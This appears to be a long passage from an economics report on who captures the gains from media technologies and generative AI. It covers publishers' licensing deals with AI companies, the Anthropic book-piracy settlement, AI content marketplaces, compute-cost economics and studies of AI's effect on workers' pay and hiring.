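An intermediary can still gain more than the other sellers in its market in an economy like this, because Nordhaus measures how sellers and buyers divide the gain, while the lunch-money argument is about how sellers divide their part of it. The photograph from the previous section shows how both can be true. One customer used to pay $200 for it, and the photographer and agency took $100 each. Now 400 customers pay $1 each, and the photographer gets $100 in total and the agency $300. The original customer saves $199. If the 399 new customers would each have paid $3 for the picture, they gain $2 each, or $798. Buyers are $997 better off, the agency is $200 better off and the photographer gains nothing, so the agency took all of the sellers'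 gain but only about a sixth of the total.

Some of what intermediaries gain is not a return on innovation. When Shutterstock cut its minimum payment from 25 cents a picture to 10, money moved from contributors to the company without making any picture cheaper to take or deliver. Nordhaus's figure is also an average across very different industries. It is close to zero for weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, and much higher for drugs with strong patents. Media firms with copyrights or broadcast licences may be closer to the drug companies.

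Nordhaus's calculation also gives reason for caution about market values, including the ones Shapiro uses. In the late 1990s the shares of American technology companies gained about $6 trillion in value. Nordhaus showed that a gain that large would make sense if the companies could capture 90% of the surplus from their innovations. By his estimates of what innovators actually kept, the gain should have been about $400 billion. High valuations for today's platforms may prove correct, but they measure what investors expect, not what the platforms have earned.

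Buyers also seem to be gaining a great deal from generative AI. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports how much representative samples of American adults said they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. The later average implies a total benefit of $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The median was only $11.40, so a minority of users account for most of the total. Users could gain this much whether AI developers' profits are large or small.

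### How much weight the comparison can bear

These five cases are famous partly because they dramatically changed who got paid. Some less dramatic cases turned out differently. Digital visual effects threatened model makers and animators in the early 1990s, but the number of technical credits on big-budget films rose sharply over the next two decades. Credits don't measure pay, but Davies and colleagues found that wages across film and music grew about as fast as wages in the rest of the American economy.

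Independent video games are a more mixed case. Once developers could sell through online shops, they no longer needed a publisher to put discs in stores, and the number of independent games released each year on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, rose from 12 in 2006 to more than 8,600. But developers came to depend on Steam instead, and its owner, Valve, is one of the platforms in Shapiro's winning group.

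American newspapers multiplied without any firm controlling them. CJR's *What 19th-Century Media Can Teach Us About the Future* (2026) reports 37 at the end of the Revolutionary War and more than 20,000 in 1900, over half of the world's newspapers. Steam presses and cheap paper helped, but so did postal policy, a growing population and copyright law that let editors reprint each other's stories. Readers and small publishers clearly gained. The figures don't show what the writers earned.

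Other events affected the same people at the same time as the technology. Sound film arrived just before the Depression, and from 1920 to 1933 Prohibition closed many bars and restaurants that had employed musicians. The union's membership fell from 146,326 in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, then recovered as legal drinking returned. Theatre work did not recover. Leiter gives 4,100 theatre musicians in 1934 and 4,085 in 1950, long after the Depression and Prohibition had ended, so sound film must have caused most of that loss. The effect of the 1942 recording ban is harder to judge because a wartime shortage of shellac was also limiting record production. Piracy makes it hard to separate the effect of streaming on musicians from the effect of free copying.

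The income data are limited. The figures for novelists come mostly from one London publisher, and the best figures for an individual photographer come from one man who talked to *Wired*. Nearly all the evidence after 1600 is American or British, and in both countries copyright is easy to sell outright. Performers earn money when radio stations play their records in Britain but not in the United States, so who gains from the same technology can differ even between these two countries.

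Five cases are also too few to separate the explanations. If each of the five explanations is either present or absent in a case, there are 32 possible combinations, and five technologies can show at most five. Several explanations tend to occur together. The major labels, for example, have hard-to-replace catalogues, strong legal rights and few competitors, and no case has hard-to-replace catalogues without strong legal rights.

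Comparisons within a single case are more reliable, because the groups being compared lived through the same wars and depressions. Koenig's study of television, the study of book prices by Li, MacGarvie and Moser, and the study of AI pictures by Goldberg and Lam all make such comparisons. These studies can show fairly well how a particular law or substitute affected prices, sales or pay. They can't show how often intermediaries gain when a technology makes media cheaper, because that would require a list of all such technologies, including the ones nobody thought worth studying.

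## Payments from AI companies to publishers, labels and creators

AI developers need text, pictures and music, and since 2023 they have paid some of the companies that own them. These payments allow a first direct test of the claim that intermediaries take most of the gain. Developers use the works in two ways. During training, a model learns from trillions of words and can then answer questions without looking anything up. During retrieval, an AI system fetches web pages when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them. Developers can train on an old archive once, but they have to fetch news every day.

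News publishers entered these negotiations after two bad decades. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to about $10 billion in 2022, by the Pew Research Center's estimates, as advertisers moved online, largely to Google and Facebook. In return the platforms sent publishers readers, but not reliably. Facebook's referrals to 792 news and media sites fell by 58% between 2018 and 2024, according to the analytics company Chartbeat. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026), Courtney Radsch, who studies competition and journalism, says that Google sent a site one reader for every two pages it collected in its early years and now sends about one for every 13 to 16. By her figures, Anthropic's ratio has been as low as one for every 73,000, though Anthropic collects some of those pages for training,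 which sends sites no readers.

### The main deals

Most contracts are secret, so the sums in the table come from press reports and from what companies told investors.

| Buyer and seller | Sum | Creators' part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's products | No announced share for journalists |
| Amazon and the New York Times, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | No announced share for journalists |
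| Microsoft and HarperCollins, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years | $2,500, if the author agreed |
| AI developers and Taylor & Francis, 2024 | About $75 million | Royalties under existing contracts |
| AI developers and Wiley, 2024 | About $44 million | Royalties under existing contracts |
| Udio with Universal and Warner, and Suno with Warner, 2025 | Undisclosed | Artists choose whether to join new products; split of settlement money undisclosed |

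News Corp's deal works out at $50 million a year, or about half a percent of its revenue. The Times gets a little under 1% of its revenue from Amazon. Selling access to existing articles costs almost nothing, so most of this money is profit, but it could not pay for a newsroom. The Times has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft since 2023 and spent $10.8 million on the case in 2024, about half a year of Amazon's payments. Across the industry, publishers are both signing deals with AI companies and suing them. In October 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) listed Reach and CNN as Google's newest AI news partners and USA Today Co as the newest publisher to sue OpenAI.

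Direct deals go mostly to the largest groups (Rijo, 2026, *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*). At a tenth of a cent a page, a publisher would need 50 billion page requests a year to match News Corp's income from OpenAI.

Journalists on a publisher's staff usually don't own what they write, so they can't withhold it from AI companies. The French newspaper Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of what it earns from AI deals, extending an arrangement it had made under a French law that entitles journalists to part of the money platforms pay for news.

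In books, the author's position depended on who held the right to license the work for AI training. HarperCollins, which News Corp also owns, asked each author's permission, probably because its contracts did not clearly give it that right. Authors who agreed got half the fee. Academic authors often sign their copyright over to the publisher. Taylor & Francis and Wiley sold access to academic work without asking the authors, and Wiley confirmed that its authors could not opt out. The academic deals fit Doctorow's argument, since publishers collected new income under old contracts. The HarperCollins offer fits less well because, although authors could only take it or leave it, those who accepted got more than they would have by refusing.

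Universal, Sony and Warner sued Udio and Suno in June 2024 for copying recordings to train their song generators. In late 2025 Universal and Warner settled with Udio, which agreed to launch a licensed service whose songs users cannot move to other platforms. Warner also settled with Suno, which promised licensed models and limits on downloads. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno at the end of that year. The restrictions on moving songs may be worth more to the labels than the undisclosed payments. A song that stays on Udio can't collect plays on Spotify, so it doesn't reduce Universal's and Warner's shares of the royalty pool there.

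Licensing deals did not protect news sites' traffic for long. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch reports that publishers with licences at first got many more clicks from AI answers than other publishers. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost vanished, and click-through rates from AI systems had fallen sixfold. In a survey described in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*, only a third of users said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers.

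### The Anthropic settlement

The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay owners of book copyrights. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). In June 2025, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that piracy was not. Anthropic settled before a trial on the piracy.

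The settlement covers 482,460 titles, about 7% of the alleged downloads. Many downloads were duplicates, and others were excluded because the book lacked a standard book number or a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Some authors missed out because their publisher had never registered the book, and Macmillan has offered to make up the loss to its authors.

Owners claimed 440,490 of the titles, an unusually high rate for a class action. The court set aside about $101.5 million for the lawyers, less than 7% of the fund, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Every title gets the same amount, about $3,150. A self-published author who owns all the rights keeps the whole sum. For books from trade publishers and university presses, the author and publisher split the money equally unless either side shows that the contract provides otherwise,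 so an author with one publisher gets about $1,570 by default.

Textbooks have no default split between author and publisher, because educational publishers' contracts vary. In October 2026 a textbook authors' association complained to the judge that the process for resolving disputes was confusing, full of errors and biased toward publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). The complaint may concern a lot of money, since Authors Alliance's *The Anthropic Settlement* (2025) predicted that many of the titles would be scholarly books and textbooks from the largest academic publishers. Publishers are also contesting authors' shares of payments for out-of-print books, whose rights may have returned to the author. By contrast, Wizards of the Coast, which owns about 400 Dungeons & Dragons books outright, is giving its $1.2 million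 from the settlement to the people who wrote them.

The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The first payments, $2,203.56 a title or about 70% of the total, went out in the week of 23 November. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit of $450 million plus interest, which is due within 30 days of its 19 November stock market listing, or by about 19 December. Payments for disputed titles will come later, once the owners settle or a court-appointed special master decides the dispute.

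The equal split is far better for authors than the lunch-money argument would predict, but the money is compensation for piracy, not payment for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could buy one copy of each book and train on it. At $20 each, the 482,460 books would cost about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement. Wherever courts agree with Alsup, a developer negotiating over training rights can fall back on buying copies. In the HarperCollins deal, a developer still paid far more than the price of a copy, presumably to avoid the legal risk. Alsup's decision on training applies only to the three named writers, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it.

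### Marketplaces for AI answers

Rob Kelly has logged 99 AI licensing deals and finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Several companies now run marketplaces where AI developers can pay for retrieval instead.

Cloudflare, whose network handles about a fifth of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites in July 2025. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages. Cloudflare also introduced pay-per-crawl, which lets a site set a price per page. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price, and the crawler gets the page only if it agrees to pay. The payment doesn't depend on how many users see an answer that draws on the page.

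Microsoft opened its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026, according to Duque (2026), in *Can content licensing marketplaces level the playing field?*. Publishers set terms there, and payment depends on how much AI products use their work. ProRata, a start-up, runs its own AI search service and plans to pay publishers half of the advertising revenue, divided by each source's estimated contribution:

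payment to a publisher = ½ × revenue from the answer × the publisher's share of it

If an answer earns 2 cents and one newspaper supplied 30% of it, the newspaper gets 0.3 cents. Someone has to estimate the 30%, and the publisher cannot easily check that estimate.

These companies' fees vary widely. TollBit, another start-up, charges publishers nothing, while ProRata's take rate is 50%. Radsch objects that rates of 30% to 50% resemble those of app stores and of Google's advertising business, which an American court found to be an illegal monopoly. But a percentage alone does not show that a company is earning a rent. ProRata has to build the search service and sell the advertisements, while a company that only collects tolls has much lower costs. When the price is a tenth of a cent a page, it matters more to a publisher than the take rate.

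Radsch's stronger criticism is of companies that both buy content and run the market for it. Radsch and Karina Montoya made this criticism in a 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The report draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations. AI answers reduce visits to news sites, and publishers who need to replace the lost income turn to marketplaces run by some of the companies whose AI products reduced those visits. Microsoft buys content for its own AI products, so it gains when prices are low, and it can see what every seller earns because it owns the marketplace. NBC was in a similar position when it acted as the agent for performers it also hired.

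Nobody has shown that Microsoft has used its marketplace against publishers, who may learn more from its usage reports than they would from a private contract. Google worries publishers more. It has been expanding a "pay-per-value" licensing programme (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). A publisher that keeps its work out of Google's AI answers risks becoming harder to find in ordinary search, so its alternative to a deal is very poor. Pachal (2026) finds that buyers generally set the price in these markets (*Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*).

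Blocking does not fully solve this, because some crawlers ignore it. The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* puts the share that do at 12.9%, up from 3.3% six months earlier. Pachal also describes data brokers who resell scraped content, a business worth an estimated $1 billion. A scraper can supply the same articles that a publisher is withholding, whereas BMI could offer broadcasters only substitutes for ASCAP's songs.

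### One publisher against all of them

A single work adds almost nothing to a large model. Sag, a copyright scholar, calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. A developer would lose very little without the Times but would be in serious trouble without any publishers.

A simple calculation shows how much difference acting together could make. Suppose 1,000 equal publishers own all the text a developer can use, and the developer earns

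$10 billion × s^0.1

a year, where s is the share of the text it has. Losing half the text would cost it about 7% of its income. Publishers lose nothing by licensing, and each publisher or group splits equally with the developer the income that depends on its text. The table assumes that everyone outside the group keeps supplying text.

| Publishers refusing together | Developer's yearly loss if they refuse | Payment to each if they settle |
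|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| 500 | $670 million | $0.67 million |
| 900 | $2.06 billion | $1.14 million |
| 990 | $3.69 billion | $1.86 million |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $5 million |

The publishers would get $500 million in total if they negotiated one by one and $5 billion if they negotiated together. The tenfold difference comes from the exponent of 0.1. A smaller exponent would make the difference larger, because the developer would lose less by going without any one text. Most of the gain depends on the last few publishers joining. With half of them in the group, each member gets only a third more than it would alone.

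Publishers outside the group have good reason to stay out. While the group's 900 publishers refuse to sell, each of the other 100 adds about $8 million to the developer's income and can ask for $4 million, over three times what members would get by settling. Country and blues writers outside ASCAP gained this way in 1941, when broadcasters turned to BMI.

The last row of the table overstates what publishers could achieve. Developers can still use government documents, old books and text they have already collected, and a boycott cannot remove an article from a model already trained on it. Publishers have more leverage over retrieval than over training, because few of them cover any one event and the information soon goes out of date. But copyright does not protect facts, so a chatbot can get the news from a single newspaper that allows crawlers, even if the others block them. Radsch argues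 that publishers have more bargaining power than their behavior usually suggests, which is true of publishers as a group and of the few with exclusive material.

### Collective licences, courts and fixed fees

Publishers have begun to organise. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to buy a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers many publishers' content for use in AI search, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026). British news organisations formed a group called SPUR to set common standards for access, and Digiday suggests that marketplaces could put such standards into practice. In Denmark, a collective with 99% of the country's publishers signed up with ProRata. The Danish deal comes close to the last row of the table, but it covers only text in Danish, and ProRata is a small buyer.

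Competition law can hinder collective bargaining, because companies that agree on a price may be running a cartel. American broadcasters got ASCAP's terms changed partly through competition law. The Open Markets Institute wants the law to let publishers bargain as a group with AI developers. How the group divides the money would matter as much to creators as how much it wins. ASCAP's rules favoured publishers and established writers, and Shutterstock's contributor fund rewards quantity.

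American courts could raise every owner's bargaining power by ruling that training needs permission, but so far they haven't agreed on whether it does. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm. But Chhabria thought training would often be illegal where AI output flooded the market for the original works. In Germany, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found no copies of Getty's pictures in Stable Diffusion.

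Radsch thinks the new marketplaces may help owners in court, because American judges ask whether a use damages the market for a work, and thousands of publishers are now selling licences for AI use. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected a version of this argument, since an owner can't count lost licence fees as harm unless the law already requires a licence. Even after a clear victory, a publisher that owns the copyright could license its whole catalogue, while an independent writer with two books would still have too little text to interest a developer.

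A statutory licence, like the two-cent licence of 1909, would let developers use any work for a set fee without negotiating. According to Radsch's Brookings article, a European Parliament study recommended this system, with a regulator setting the royalties. A House of Lords committee wanted Britain to rule out any copyright exception for AI training and rely on licences that owners agree to. Radsch prefers a statutory system from which publishers could withdraw to make their own deals. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed that developers pay a share of their revenue for training on any work they had lawfully accessed.

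Fixed fees have had mixed results. The two-cent rate prevented a monopoly in piano rolls but lost much of its value to inflation. Under laws that make platforms pay for news, a company can avoid paying if it can do without the news. Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year under a 2023 law, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead. In 2024 Meta also said it would not renew the deals it had made with Australian publishers under a similar law. AI developers would find it harder to avoid a fee that covered all text and applied wherever they sold their products.

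### Large owners and large developers

One objection to licensing is that it helps companies that are already big. Sag argues that a training licence is worth the trouble only when one company holds clear rights to a huge collection, and that too few such companies exist to supply enough text. The deals so far fit the first claim, as Radsch's report found that local newspapers, publishers in smaller languages and individual creators were almost entirely outside the market. But Sag's argument is weaker for a collective or statutory licence, because AI companies would not have to find and bargain with each owner.

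Licensing could also protect the largest AI developers from competitors. If the licences needed for a good model cost $500 million a year, they would take up 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but five times the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. The disadvantage would last, because the text needs constant updating. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) describes a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost all their advantage within a day and a half without fresh data on each reader's clicks. Radsch's *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026) adds that private deals discourage lawsuits and let the big developers set the conditions for access to data. Reddit, the discussion site, made deals of $60 million with both OpenAI and Google.

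The effect depends on how the licence is priced. A marketplace with public prices helps small developers, who can't afford a team to negotiate with publishers or promise to cover their customers' legal costs, as Microsoft and Google can. A fee set as a percentage of revenue, like the one ASCAP charged radio stations, would remove most of the difference in cost relative to revenue. At 5%, the large developer in the example would pay $2.5 billion and the start-up $5 million. Radsch also cites scholars who think developers can often replace one source of data with another, which would limit any advantage from a particular deal.

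A fee at that level would raise far more than the deals described here, but a very large number of people would share the money. If half of the $2.5 billion went to publishers and the rest to five million creators, each creator would receive an average of $250 a year.

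## Where the income from AI goes so far

Payments for content are a small part of what AI developers spend. Their biggest cost is computing power, and in late 2026 the companies that supply it earn far more profit from AI than the developers do.

A payment for AI can pass through four kinds of company. An application firm sells a finished product, such as a coding assistant or a research tool for lawyers. It often pays an AI developer for each use of the model behind the product. The developer rents computers from a cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which fills its data centres with chips, mostly from Nvidia. Some companies do several of these jobs. Google develops models, runs a cloud business and designs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell applications as well as access to their models.

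### Following $100 through the industry

Suppose a business pays $100 to an application firm. In the table, the firm passes half of this to an AI developer, and the cloud company spends half of its income on chips. Both proportions are guesses, since few application firms publish accounts. The other two come from real companies. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). NVIDIA reported a gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making the product, of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October.

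| | Receives | Pays to suppliers | Keeps for other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | $100.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| AI developer | $50.00 | $27.50 | $22.50 |
| Cloud company | $27.50 | $13.75 | $13.75 |
| Chip maker | $13.75 | $3.47 | $10.28 |

The chip maker receives the least, $13.75, but about $9.20 of that would be operating profit at Nvidia's current margins. A developer with Anthropic's third-quarter results would lose about $1.70 on its $50.

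Computing may cost Anthropic more than the table assumes. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) uses the same stock market filing and gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which together would be 74% of revenue. The research figure may include other research costs. If it doesn't, the cloud company would get $37 instead of the table's $27.50.

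The latest quarterly results show how uneven the profits are.

| Company and quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Anthropic, to 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI, to 30 September 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | −109% |

The two developers' figures are not quite comparable. OpenAI's loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Anthropic's loss includes its share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those costs, it had a margin of 15% (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic also counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them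 (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). Even so, Anthropic is close to breaking even, while OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns.

Nvidia's revenue was more than four times that of both developers together, so the developers' customers cannot have paid for most of the chips. Large technology companies buy chips for their own products and to build capacity before demand arrives, and can pay for them with income from older businesses such as advertising. The biggest of these companies accounted for about $60 billion of Nvidia's sales that quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

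Suppliers also finance their customers. Google agreed in March to buy about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon has invested too, and will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Some of the suppliers' AI revenue therefore depends on their own investments, and on Anthropic eventually earning enough from users to justify them.

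### What is scarce, and who can enter

Competing with Nvidia takes a good chip design, software that programmers already know and space in the few factories that can make such chips. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, which makes it harder for rivals to get that space. But some of Nvidia's customers design their own chips, which compete with Nvidia's. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Nvidia has forecast that its gross margin will slip to 71–72% next quarter, which could be due to competition or to the launch of a new generation of chips.

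Some of the income from AI goes to cloud companies, which own data centres with a power supply. These take years to build. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on revenue of $33 billion, a margin of 35%, though much of it came from ordinary computing rather than AI. Computing power is scarce enough that buyers in a hurry pay a high premium. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, and according to its filing this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals.

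The long-term deals are cheaper but shift risk to Anthropic. It must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computers, while many of its own customers can leave with little or no notice. The radio networks' contracts with their affiliates were similarly lopsided. Anthropic's total commitments are about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic is not in immediate difficulty. It has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

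Economists disagree about how much competition there will be among developers. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) argue that large firms have an advantage because training a model is very expensive but each additional use is cheap. If a developer spends $5 billion on a model and sells a trillion answers, it has to recover half a cent on each. A rival that spends the same but sells a tenth as many has to recover 5 cents. One model can also do many jobs, so a developer that leads in coding can spread its costs over law and customer service too. Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers but warn that a few of them could come to dominate the market.

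Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Old Moats for New Models*, which applies Teece's theory of complementary assets to AI. They argue that developers' knowledge is hard to protect, but that established companies control many of the other things entrants need, such as computing power. They predict a concentrated industry in which newcomers take subordinate roles.

The results so far fit the second half of that argument better than the first. Suppliers of computing power are taking most of the profit, but no developer has secured a lasting lead. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), OpenAI then regained momentum with new models and "aggressive price cuts", while Anthropic's growth slowed.

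Application firms are the easiest to start because anyone can rent a model. They can win their customers' trust and own a product that fits how those customers work. Their weakness is that the model developers who supply them also compete with them. Anthropic, for example, sells coding tools to businesses and rents its models to other companies that make coding tools. A developer can see from usage which products are succeeding, much as Microsoft can see what publishers earn in its content marketplace.

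### Falling prices and free models

AI developers charge by the token. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a general knowledge test. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

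Customers' bills have not fallen nearly as fast as the price per token. Many customers move to better models as soon as they appear, and newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but produces ten times as many tokens saves the customer nothing. Nolan reports that price cuts with new versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is only about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned. The customers it had a year earlier had increased their spending about ninefold.

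Open-weight models put more pressure on developers because a company can download one and run it without paying the developer for each use. Many of the best come from China. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models, which he described as good, fast and cheap. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had depended on models from developers that sell rival tools. In March 2026 it acknowledged that it had built its own model on top of one from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.

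If the application firm in the $100 example switched to an open-weight model, it would rent computers directly and the developer would get nothing. By Kahn's figures, serving customers costs Anthropic about 15% of its revenue. If the open-weight model cost as much to run, the firm would pay the cloud company about $7 and could keep the other $43 or charge its customers less. The cloud company would get about $7 instead of $27.50, because the firm would no longer be paying for a developer's training and research. Open-weight competition therefore reduces the income of suppliers as well as developers, unless cheaper AI leads people to use much more of it. A firm that never switches can still gain, because being able to switch to the free model helps it negotiate with a developer.

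Nvidia may be counting on that extra use. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models. Azoulay and his co-authors wrote that the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that used openness as a weapon against other large companies. Nvidia sells chips that run models from any developer, so it could gain from taking that role if wider use made up for lower spending on training. But Nvidia also sells most of these chips, and once it owns Hugging Face, it might favour models that run best on its own hardware.

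### What users gain

By the survey estimate, American users gain $172 billion a year from AI chatbots, or $43 billion a quarter. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI gets most of its revenue from businesses, so its consumer products brought in less than $5 billion worldwide in the third quarter. On these figures, American consumers gained more than eight times as much from all chatbots as consumers worldwide paid OpenAI.

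The survey's respondents valued the loss of every chatbot at an average of $124.50 a month. No single developer could charge anything near that, because someone who lost only ChatGPT could use Gemini or Claude the next day, often for free. If the main chatbots merged, users would have no alternative, so the size of their gain depends heavily on several developers continuing to compete.

The gains from AI are harder to trace in businesses. A law firm that drafts contracts in half the time may charge its clients less, pay its lawyers more or keep the difference, depending on how much competition it faces from other firms. This is one reason researchers study wages.

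### What reaches workers

The most careful evidence on pay comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect, including journalists, accountants and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Because only some employers encouraged chatbot use, the researchers could compare how the pay of similar workers changed after ChatGPT appeared.

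AI users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Neither their earnings nor their hours changed detectably, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay. For someone who earns $50,000, a 3% saving is worth $1,500 a year, of which the worker would receive $45 to $105 in pay. Employers did not necessarily keep the rest, because some workers may have used the saved time to do better work or take a break. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies could hand whole tasks to AI agents.

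Freelancers have less protection than employees because a client can stop hiring them after any job. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, Upwork freelancers in writing and other exposed work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than those in less exposed fields. A good record did not protect them. These results cover only the first months after the release, but they resemble the fall in sales of human-made stock pictures.

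AI may also be making it harder for young people to find work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed workers in the same firms, while employment of older workers in those occupations held steady. Because the comparison is within firms, a general slowdown, such as the one in the technology industry, is less likely to explain the whole result. Firms may still have been cutting junior jobs in those occupations for other reasons. Pay changed little, so firms adjusted mainly through hiring.

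A March 2026 Anthropic study by Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. It did find that young people were about 14% less likely to start a new job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI, but the ADP study also found the effect among young workers in exposed occupations. The Danish findings are compatible with both studies, since employers can hire fewer beginners without changing wages.

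### What the media cases predict, and how AI differs

In the media cases, income tended to go to whoever owned what stayed scarce, and buyers gained most where new sellers could enter. If AI follows that pattern, chip makers and cloud companies will earn high profits while computing power is short, and users will gain a lot while developers compete. The pattern also suggests that developers will struggle to keep much income until they own something customers can't easily replace. Spotify was in that position for years. Its revenue grew fast, but it could not do without its suppliers. Suppliers' profits may not last either, as NBC and the traditional photo agencies found.

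Unlike printing or radio, AI can replace the person who makes the work. In the bargaining rule, this lowers the creator's outside option, since former clients can generate something similar. AI can also learn what employees know and make it available to others. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of a customer support company by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, but newer agents improved the most and the most skilled improved very little. Those skilled agents were in much the same position as photographers whose pictures train an image generator.

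Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, explore where this might lead. Their model has a head office and two local managers, for example in a chain of cafés. Each manager can put effort into learning the tastes of the neighbourhood. Let λ be the factor by which this effort becomes more valuable when head office runs both cafés together, and α the fraction of its value that the manager could get without head office. Head office should own the cafés if

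λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make the manager's effort more than 60% more valuable. This condition doesn't apply while only the manager knows the neighbourhood. Head office can't use the café without the manager then, so the manager should own it. With AI that learns local tastes from sales records, head office can use the café without the manager. Managers who own neither the café nor the knowledge would have nothing to bargain with in a dispute with head office.

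Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers. They see early evidence of this, but much of it concerns older information technology. Their condition for these changes is about efficiency, not how much a manager's pay would fall. The changes would move income from workers to the owners of AI and of the firms that use it.

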